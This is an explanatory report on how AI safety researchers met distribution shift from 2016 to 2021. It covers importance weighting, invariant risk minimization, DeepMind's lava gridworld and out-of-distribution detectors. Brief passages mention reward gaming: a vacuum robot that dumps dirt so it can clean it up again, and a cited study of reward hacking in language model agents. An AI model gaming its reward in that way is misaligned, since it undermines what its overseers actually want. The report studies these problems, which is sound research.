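# Why machine learning safety research met distribution shift with benchmarks and augmentation rather than causal invariance, 2016–2021

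## Distribution shift and the main ways of responding to it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning system and the data it meets in use. It causes many of the failures in practice of systems that did well in tests. From 2016 onward, researchers worried about AI accidents treated it as a safety problem. Most of them built harder test sets, altered or enlarged the training data, or built detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers, drawing on statistics and causal inference, proposed searching the training data for relations that stay the same when conditions change. Few safety researchers used this approach, and the reasons are open to dispute.

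### Training data, test data and three kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ for its label, such as "cow". The training examples come from a distribution $p_0(x, y)$ and the examples met in use come from another, $p^*(x, y)$. Ordinary training makes no use of $p^*$. It takes $n$ labelled examples from $p_0$ and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average error on them:

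$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The average is a valid estimate of expected error only for the population the sample came from. A held-out test set from $p_0$ has the same limit, so a model can score well on it and still fail under $p^*$.

No method works for every possible $p^*$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simple example in which photographs of cats and dogs do not change but the two labels swap. Unlabelled photographs cannot reveal this swap. Any response to distribution shift therefore rests on an assumption about what will change and what will stay the same.

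The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y|x)$ is how likely each label is given that input.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ does not. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may have to label cartoons of them, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat". The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's error by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ so that examples typical of use count for more. To estimate the ratio, an engineer can train a second classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled inputs collected in use. The weight becomes infinite for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, so the correction fails for cartoons if the training data could only contain photographs.

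The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drinks, so a system trained in one region will give the wrong name in another. *Dive into Deep Learning* offers little for this case beyond collecting new labels and training further, though a model can be updated gradually if the relation changes slowly.

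Inputs can also be of a new kind. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet, finds one in an office and tries to wash it with soap. If the system has no label for pets, any label it chooses will be wrong. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) therefore separates such novel instances from the usual definitions of shift, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls them semantic shift.

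Authors use these terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates "label shift" with an added class, but most authors reserve the term for a change in how common each label is, as when pneumonia becomes more frequent in winter. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used even more loosely. Literally, it covers any input from a distribution other than the training distribution, including both cartoons and pets, but some authors restrict it to inputs that share no content with the training classes. This report uses the literal sense below.

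### Cows, camels and spurious correlations

A picture of a cow on a beach became the standard illustration of distribution shift. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows in different places. The tagger returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for cows in a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach contained no animal and included "water", "beach" and "seashore".

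*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then fail on cows on sand. The link between green and "cow" is a spurious correlation, which is an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold in other environments. An environment, or domain, is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country, hospital or camera, and labelled as such.

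Their example has two environments, each from a different country. In one, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other, 90% do. Suppose that camels stand in deserts at the same rates, that cows and camels are equally common, and that the two environments are equally large. Background alone then gives the right answer for 85% of the pooled photographs. Suppose also that the network can identify the animal from its shape with 80% accuracy in both countries, and that the two cues err independently. When the cues disagree, the model with the lowest pooled error follows the background. In a third country where 10% of cows and 90% of camels stand on grass, the background is wrong 90% of the time, while shape is still 80% accurate.

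The difference between 80% and 90% in the training environments was already a sign that the correlation was unstable, but ERM pools the environments and averages that difference away. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that common practice also shuffles the data deliberately. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike but discarded the record of what varied from writer to writer.

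This kind of failure does not fit neatly into the three-part scheme above. Given the whole photograph, the correct label for a cow on a beach is "cow" in every country, so $p(y|x)$ has not changed and the case counts as covariate shift. But the relation between the label and one feature of the photograph, its background, has changed. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines the situation using a content feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and an environmental feature, whose relation to the label varies. A model that relies on the environmental feature fails even though the true labelling rule has not changed.

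Beery and colleagues also measured how large the effect can be. They used 57,868 images from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes) in the American Southwest, and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. The classifier misclassified 19.06% of animals in new images from the same ten locations and 41.04% in images from nine locations it had never seen. The mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a change in label frequencies probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Background scenery therefore probably does not explain all of the gap, since lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ from trap to trap.

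Their set-up, with training on several known environments and testing on unseen ones, is an instance of domain generalization. It is also an example of a natural shift, which occurs in unaltered, newly collected data. Researchers make a corruption benchmark, by contrast, by applying fixed artificial distortions, such as noise or fog, to ordinary test images. Both kinds of test measure how much a shift reduces a model's performance, but neither provides a way to prevent the loss.

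### Four responses and what each requires

Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a system given inputs from $p^*$. It should often perform well, and when it performs badly, there should be some signal of this so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. Augmentation, pretraining and causal invariance mainly serve the first goal, and OOD detection serves the second.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data that keep their labels. An engineer blurs, crops, flips or recolours a photograph of a cow and trains the model to answer "cow" each time. Someone has to choose these transformations, and in choosing each one they assume that the property it changes has no bearing on the label. If they are right and that property is the one that varies in use, the model performs better there. But blurring and flipping leave the cow on grass, so the model can still learn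 to associate grass with the label. To break that link, the engineer would have to suspect the background in advance and paste cows onto other scenes.

Pretraining means training first on a large, broad dataset and then adapting the model to the task at hand. It needs more data, but researchers don't have to guess which property will vary. They hope the broad dataset already contains cows on beaches, or at least teaches the network to represent animals separately from scenery. A further question is whether pretrained models resist shift better than their ordinary test accuracy would predict, an advantage that later researchers named effective robustness. The camera-trap study gives reason for caution about both pretraining and augmentation. Beery and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used random crops, flips and colour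 distortion throughout, but the error still doubled. The study doesn't show that the methods are useless, because it had no comparison without them, and both have become far more elaborate since 2018.

OOD detection adds a score for how unfamiliar the input looks, without changing the prediction. If the score is above some threshold, the system abstains or calls for help. The score may come from the classifier's own output, from the distance to known examples, or from a model of how probable the input is. Somebody has to set the threshold, and lowering it catches more errors but also sends more harmless inputs to a human. Detection suits the robot and the pet, where no label on the list is correct. It is less promising for a camel in a green field, because grass and camels are both familiar and only the combination is rare. If the detector misses that rare combination, the system will label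 the camel a "cow" with high confidence.

Causal invariance is the property that the relation between a target and its causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. For example, the features that make an animal a cow are the same in every country, but the scenery in the photograph varies. Methods based on this property compare environments and keep only the relations that hold across them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. These methods try to identify irrelevant properties from the data, whereas augmentation requires the engineer to specify them.

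Invariance methods need a training set divided into labelled environments, and the spurious relation has to differ between them. If cows stood on grass 85% of the time in both countries, comparing the countries would not distinguish the effect of background from that of shape. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up whose data failed this condition completely. The company was developing a blood test for a disease of older men, and took its disease samples from patients and its healthy samples from university students. Age, hormone levels and diet then separated sick from healthy almost perfectly. Dividing such data by source does not help, because every patient sample is sick and every student sample is healthy, so there is no second environment in which to check whether the relation holds.

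Causal invariance is easily confused with an older idea, domain adaptation by matching features, which trains the network until its internal features have the same distribution in every environment. Beery and colleagues tried a version of this on the camera-trap images and saw no improvement. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a true cause of the label may be more common in one environment than another, and that a method that forces its distribution to match would discard it. They require only that the relation between features and label stay the same across environments. A failure of feature matching is therefore weak evidence against causal invariance.

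### What counts as safety research, and the claim to test

Safety research here means research agendas concerned with accident risk, along with empirical papers by the same researchers or with the same stated aim. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended harm from a badly designed AI system, for instance one with the wrong objective or a careless training process. Safety research in this sense excludes the work of Beery and colleagues, who wanted to recognize wildlife, and of Arjovsky and colleagues, who present IRM as a contribution to machine learning in general.

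Others define safety research more broadly. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) reviewed some 300 papers and listed pretraining, augmentation, domain generalization and OOD detection side by side as safety techniques. They also complain that machine learning researchers use the word "safety" loosely. Liu and colleagues divide AI safety into security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy" (wide access to AI research), and they tie invariance methods closely to fairness. Under either of these broader definitions, much of the work on invariance is safety research, and the charge that safety researchers neglected it largely fails. The narrower definition gives the charge a fair chance of being true, though some cases remain doubtful because individual researchers published both inside and outside safety research so defined.

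The claim is that between 2016 and 2021 safety researchers responded to distribution shift mainly with test sets, augmentation, pretraining and detectors, and seldom with causal invariance. Even if that is accurate as a count of papers, it doesn't explain why, because three quite different histories would produce the same count.

It is hard to believe that these researchers knew nothing about invariance, even though they came from deep learning and the relevant ideas lay in statistics journals. Amodei and colleagues cite Jerzy Neyman, Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl, three founders of causal inference, and recommend counterfactual reasoning as a way to think about shift. They do not cite invariant causal prediction, the statistical forerunner of IRM, and may not have known of that method in 2016.

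Researchers may have known about causal invariance but not pursued it. If so, their papers would mention the approach, perhaps with approval, but report no experiments with it. Their reasons might have been practical, such as the lack of environment labels in the standard datasets, or they might have judged that larger and more varied data would solve the problem sooner.

**Invariance was tried and rejected.** This explanation requires direct comparisons in which invariance methods did no better than ERM, and some sign that safety researchers gave them up as a result. Researchers could hardly have tried invariance on deep image classifiers before 2019. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, invariant causal prediction applied only to linear models, and its computation grew exponentially with the number of variables, while even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. The explanation may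 therefore differ by year, since the same researchers could have been unaware of invariance in 2016, aware of it but busy with other methods in 2019, and disappointed by it in 2021.

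## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the accident-risk agendas, 2015–2018

Three documents from these years show how early safety researchers approached distribution shift: a list of research priorities from 2015, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from 2016, and a suite of test environments that DeepMind released in 2017. *Concrete Problems* discusses it at the greatest length and is also the best evidence on whether safety researchers knew about causal methods before anyone had adapted them to deep networks.

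Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted safety problems that researchers could experiment on immediately, and distribution shift was one of the five they chose. They grouped it with problems that arise when the designer has the right objective but the training data is insufficient or badly chosen, or the model cannot express the answer. Some of them had met the problem while training speech recognizers. Systems trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy speech badly and were often highly confident in their mistakes. They feared more serious harm from systems that act. An agent controlling a power grid might be confident but wrong that a region needs more power, and overload the grid. A safety check that is itself a trained model, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear, can fail in the same way without warning.

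*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* assumes that the developer has plenty of labelled data from the training distribution $p_0$ but little or none from the test distribution $p^*$, so retraining on the new data is not an option. The paper sets two goals for a model, to perform well on $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly, and a model can meet one without the other. A speech recognizer that gets 60% of noisy words right and reports 60% confidence fails the first goal but meets the second, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

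### Importance weighting and silent failure

The approaches in *Concrete Problems* start with importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift. If $p(y|x)$ is the same in training and in use, the two conditional terms cancel in the ratio of the joint distributions, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

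The left side is the error in use, which the developer cannot measure without labels. The developer can compute the right side from only labelled training data and the weights, and use it to estimate performance on $p^*$ or to retrain the model for $p^*$.

The estimate is correct on average, but Amodei and colleagues warn that its variance from one training sample to the next is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close together. For example, suppose that $x$ is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1, and that its mean is 0 in training and $\mu$ in use. The average squared weight is then $e^{\mu^2}$, and dividing the number of training examples by this figure gives a rough count of how many are still useful. The divisor is 2.7 at $\mu = 1$, 55 at $\mu = 2$, and about 8,100 at $\mu = 3$, which leaves about 120 useful examples out of a million. The divisor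 is just as large if the input has a hundred independent features and each one shifts by only 0.3, and a photograph has thousands of pixels. The estimate's variance can be infinite even when every input in use was possible in training, as happens in the one-number example if the mean stays at 0 and the variance of $x$ doubles.

The weights are unnecessary if the family of models is well specified, meaning that it contains the true rule relating $x$ to $y$. One model is then best under both distributions, and the only remaining source of error is the limited amount of data. Amodei and colleagues doubt that real families meet this condition, since nature is often more complicated than the model. They hope that very large neural networks might come close enough, but add that even a family containing every possible computer program wouldn't solve the problem, because a finite dataset only allows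 learning among programs up to a certain length.

Their main safety objection is that the covariate shift assumption is "untestable". A developer would need labels from deployment to check it, and there are none. If the assumption is false, as in the example where the cat and dog labels swap, the model fails silently.

They therefore consider assuming that something else stays fixed. Perhaps each class looks the same as before, so that $p(x|y)$ is unchanged, and only the frequencies $p(y)$ differ. Then the inputs in use must be a mixture of the known classes:

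$$p^*(x) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,p_0(x|y)$$

A developer can refute this assumption with unlabelled data by showing that no mixture of the known classes reproduces the new inputs. But this requires a model of what the inputs look like, and Amodei and colleagues note that such methods are even more fragile when the model is wrong.

Causal invariance shares part of the weakness that Amodei and colleagues identify. It also assumes that a relation between features and label stays the same, and nobody can confirm this for a new country from unlabelled photographs. But a developer with several labelled training environments can at least check whether the relation held across them. Amodei and colleagues do not discuss this kind of check.

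### Partially specified models

Amodei and colleagues then turn to models that make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and leave the rest open. They illustrate the idea with linear regression:

$$y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v|x] = 0$$

The prediction target $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x$, with unknown weights $w^*$, plus noise $v$. The noise must have mean zero at every value of $x$, but it need not be Gaussian, and its variance may depend on $x$.

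This is enough to recover $w^*$. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and averaging removes the noise term, because $v$ averages zero at every value of $x$, and leaves $\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,w^*$. We can estimate both averages from data, and the equation has a single solution as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

Now let the distribution of $x$ change. For any candidate weights $w$, the expected squared error under the new distribution is

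$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[(y - \langle w, x\rangle)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\langle w^* - w,\, x\rangle^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[v^2\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on $w$, and the term before it is never negative and equals zero at $w = w^*$. The same weights are therefore best however the inputs shift, so the developer needs neither importance weights nor knowledge of $p^*(x)$.

This result depends mostly on the assumption of linearity. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ and the developer fits a line through the origin. The best slope is 0.75 if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and about 1.6 if it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, so a shift in the inputs changes the best fit.

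The regression example also does not cover the cow problem. Suppose a system predicts "cow" from only a rough shape score and a background score. The best weights in a country where 90% of cows stand on grass differ from the best weights where 10% do, so there is no single $w^*$ to recover. The regression example deals with inputs that change in frequency, but it gives no way to find which inputs have a stable relation to the label. Invariant risk minimization was an attempt to provide such a method.

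Economists had gone further, and Amodei and colleagues cite their work. Econometrics has many tools for partially specified models, among them instrumental variables, which handle cases where the noise $v$ does not average zero given $x$. Suppose a fish merchant wants to know how price $x$ affects sales $y$. Holidays raise both demand and price, so a plain regression of sales on price mixes the effect of price with the effect of the holiday. Storms at sea also raise the price but do not affect demand. If $z$ records storms, and every variable is measured from its average, then $\mathbb{E}[zv] = 0$ and the causal effect of price is $w^* = \mathbb{E}[zy]/\mathbb{E}[zx]$. The merchant can calculate this without a full model of the market.

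Partial specification can serve the goal of recognizing failure as well. In unsupervised risk estimation, the developer estimates a model's error rate on new data without any labels, by making assumptions only about how errors behave. Three classifiers that each answer "cow" or "camel" show how this is possible. Assume that their errors are independent given the true label, that each is equally accurate on both animals, and that each does better than chance. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$ rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For any pair, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement then equals $a_i a_j$. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of new photographs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, the three products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Solving for classifier 1 gives

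$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30}} = 0.8$$

which is an accuracy of 90%. Amodei and colleagues liked this approach because it might cope with very large shifts. The system doesn't have to predict well on strange data, only to report that its error is high. The independence assumption is a serious one, though. If all three classifiers have learned that grass means "cow", they will agree on the same wrong answers and the estimate will be far too high.

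### Causal ideas without a causal experiment

The heading of this part of *Concrete Problems* includes "causal identification", which means showing that data and stated assumptions together determine a causal effect. The text under it covers econometrics and unsupervised risk estimation but doesn't use the phrase again.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses causality more openly a page later. Some of its authors found it helpful to treat distribution shift as a kind of counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if the world had been different. For the image tagger of the previous section, the question would be how it would have labeled the same cow standing on sand. They were "excited" by recent uses of counterfactual reasoning in machine learning, but thought that much work remained before it could handle high-dimensional and complex settings.

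The works they cite here include a study of online advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues, and they cite Bottou again for the idea of machine learning with contracts. A contract guarantees that a software component will behave in a certain way whenever stated conditions hold. Amodei and colleagues observe that most learned systems are guaranteed to work only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true. A partially specified model offers a weaker but more useful contract, since the distributions need to match only on the parts that the model specifies. Bottou later co-authored *Invariant Risk Minimization*. *Concrete Problems* also acknowledges David Krueger, who later developed his own invariance method. These links are further evidence that safety researchers in 2016 were not simply unaware of causal thinking.

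"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called partially specified models "potentially promising", but said that the approach lacked development in machine learning because most of the work had been done in econometrics. The paper left open whether such models could scale to modern applications or were limited to simple situations and conservative predictions.

*Concrete Problems* is similarly hopeful about training on many distributions, because a model that works on all of them may also work on a new one. One of its authors had seen this happen in speech recognition. The paper adds that developers could combine this approach with any of its other ideas. If they combined it with partial specification, the model would assume one stable relation, and the many training distributions would reveal which relation that is. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed something close to this three years later. *Concrete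 Problems* spends half a sentence on combining the approaches and more on a warning that developers should stress-test a model trained on many distributions, using distributions very different from all those in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also asks what a system should do once it detects that its inputs are out of distribution. The system could ask a person, but there may be no time, and it may be unclear what to ask about a complicated output such as a full transcript. It could fall back on a conservative policy that is known to reach a safe state. An agent that can act has further options, such as moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well, trying a risky chemical reaction under controlled conditions first, or practising on accented speech. The paper considers this area mostly unexplored.

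"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed, as an experiment, building a speech recognizer that knows when it is uncertain. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art system on a standard dataset and then test it on other sets, including noisy and accented speech. Its results there had to be well calibrated, "if not necessarily good", without any loss of performance on the original data. A calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Ideally, a single method would do the same for text and images.

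This choice of experiment probably influenced later research more than the survey of methods did. The experiment needed an ordinary training set, several shifted test sets and a measure of confidence, all of which existed or were easy to make. It suited work on detection, calibration and stress testing, and detectors built on a classifier's own confidence scores soon followed. The causal passages contained references to econometrics and advertising and a warning about scaling, but no task that a graduate student could start on. Even so, the causal terms stayed in circulation. An undated map of safety research from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds such research, lists "Causal Identification" and "Limited-Information Maximum Likelihood" next to "Robustness to Distributional Shift", along with most of the other methods from *Concrete Problems*.

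### The research priorities of 2015

In 2015, distribution shift was hardly a topic in its own right. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared that year and became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It covers topics from unemployment to autonomous weapons, and divides the technical work on robustness into verification, validity, security and control.

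Distribution shift comes up in the discussion of verification, the attempt to prove that a system will behave as required. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. A verified system can still do harm if $\psi$ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible might dump its dirt and clean it up again. The system can also do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world. In machine learning, $\phi$ usually includes the assumption that the data in use come from the training distribution, so distribution shift makes $\phi$ false.

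Russell and colleagues doubted the guarantees then available for learning systems. Statistical learning theory can bound a trained model's error with high probability, but mostly for examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and meaningful bounds need impractically large samples. The January 2015 draft of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* calls for better ways to make strong statements about how learning algorithms will perform.

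Their long-term section comes closer to the concern that motivates causal invariance. They suggest studying how learned representations of high-level human concepts would generalize, or fail to, in "radically new contexts", and add that little work on this existed. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion from the Future of Life Institute, calls this topic "reliable generalization of concepts". A modest example is whether a network that has learned to recognize cows can still recognize one on a beach. But neither text describes a method, a dataset or a measure of success, and both discuss the topic alongside the foundations of decision theory and the difficulty of giving machines human values.

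This agenda invited largely formal work. The abstract of one project in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme cites the priorities document and proposes toy models and formal foundations for alignment, including a model of an agent that does not resist correction by its programmers. The same programme supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. That paper mentions the priorities document among earlier calls for work on safety and notes that the document discusses accidents more briefly.

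### The lava world

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned distribution shift into a task that a program could pass or fail. It presented small environments in which an agent moves about a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want. Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the reward differs from the performance function, and a robustness problem, which includes distribution shift, if the two are the same.

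In the lava world, the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test, the bridge has moved one cell up or down, at random. An agent that crossed safely in ten steps would score about 40.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the test map, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 100 units, but both agents received the whole map as input, so they could in principle have detected the lava.

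Leike and colleagues do not let the agent train on many variants of the lava world, because the test map would then resemble the training maps and would not require very strong generalization. This is a reasonable way to make a hard test, but it removes the information that an invariance method needs. On a single map, "follow this row of cells" and "keep out of the lava" earn the same reward, and there is no second environment in which the two rules would lead to different behavior. The restriction also excludes the most obvious form of augmentation, training on copies of the map with the bridge moved.

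The remedies that Leike and colleagues suggest fit this restriction. An agent could sense the lava as it goes and steer around it, or it could choose the path that stays farthest from the lava on the training map, which leaves a margin for small changes. They also recommend borrowing from robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate errors in the model of the system, and giving neural networks better estimates of uncertainty. All of these make the agent more careful, but none involves identifying which relations in the environment will persist.

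Later researchers kept the small grids but relaxed the rule. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses random 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal to test how an agent trained on a few grids performs on new ones. It measures the share of grids the agent solves separately from the share in which it enters the lava, because an agent that times out fails without doing harm. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the DeepMind environments to test shields, programs that replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones without changing its learned behaviour.

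More capable agents have since done much better on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models scored strongly negative results on the distribution shift problem before training. After reinforcement learning, their validation scores rose almost as much as their training scores, including for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The failures of 2017 may therefore have been partly due to the use of small networks trained from scratch, although broad pretraining was clearly not enough by itself. Researchers have also begun to distinguish kinds of shift more carefully. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on a 30-by-30 grid that change one of five components of the environment at a time, halfway through learning, and hold the others fixed. It reports finding no earlier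 study that had done this for all five in one environment during continuing interaction.

Leike and colleagues also gave safety researchers a reason to spend less time on distribution shift. Becoming more robust usually earns an agent more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They tentatively concluded that safety research should give specification problems higher priority.

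The argument is weak when applied to the lava world, because the agent learns nothing from the test map until it gets there, and its reward falls only once it is in the lava. The argument works better for developers. A company whose product fails on new data loses customers, so machine learning researchers with no interest in accident risk have good reason to work on distribution shift. A safety researcher who accepted this could think well of causal invariance and still leave it to others. But the same reasoning applies to corruption benchmarks and augmentation, which safety researchers took up in large numbers over the next few years. It may therefore explain why some safety researchers avoided distribution shift altogether, but not why those who worked on it chose the methods they did.

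## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, 2016–2019

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well and also to recognize when it was performing badly. Within months of *Concrete Problems*, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) offered a simple method for recognizing failure, along with test data and a way to compare results. It cites *Concrete Problems* on the danger of silent failure and describes estimating when a model is wrong as "of great concern to AI Safety". Its example is a medical model that confidently makes a wrong diagnosis when it should have flagged the case for a doctor. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied two tasks: predicting whether a classifier has mislabelled a familiar input, and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution.

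### The maximum-softmax baseline

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y = c\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the classifier's largest softmax probability as its score. Suppose a classifier for cows, camels and horses produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cow. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the score is 0.936. For a photograph of a tractor, the logits might be 2, 1 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the label "cow" for the first photograph and flags the second as unfamiliar.

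The score is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. Exponentials magnify small differences between logits, so even a small difference can produce a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But they also found that unfamiliar inputs still tend to score lower than familiar ones, which makes the score useful for detection because a detector only needs to rank inputs.

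They measured the ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}})$$

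For example, suppose three familiar photographs score 0.94, 0.88 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.81 and 0.63. The familiar photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. Researchers can use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold.

The baseline did well when the new data looked very different. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes. A digit classifier reached 85% against typeface letters. The weakest result, 61%, came from a program that labels parts of speech, which Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Its top probability on the weblogs averaged 93%. They note that these weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

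They also ran a test much like the speech experiment that Amodei and colleagues had proposed. Mixing recordings with noise from airports, restaurants and trains more than doubled a speech recognizer's errors, and the baseline separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of at least 98%. The noise raised a different network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the baseline's AUROC for that network averaged 80% over the noisy recordings and a set of Chinese speech. The score apparently depended more on how hard an input was for the classifier than on how new it was.

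*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets, treating one as familiar and another as unfamiliar. Anyone with a trained classifier and a second dataset could therefore work on the problem. A year later, Liang, Li and Srikant, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), cut the share of unfamiliar images that a detector missed from 34.7% to 4.3%, while it still accepted 95% of familiar ones.

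### Outlier exposure

The baseline never sees an unfamiliar input during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed the classifier a large collection of unrelated data and trained it to be unsure about all of it. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\right]$$

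The left term is the ordinary training loss on labelled data. The right term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the $k$ classes. If the animal classifier gave an outlier the probabilities 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, this term would be 2.40, and an even split would reduce it to 1.10. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The outliers needed no labels. For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection taken from the web, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For larger images they used the version of ImageNet with roughly 22,000 classes, excluding the standard thousand-class subset, and for text they used Wikipedia. They used different outliers for training and testing. The table shows average results for four image classifiers. "False alarms" is the share of familiar images that the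 detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers.

| Training data | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, with exposure | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

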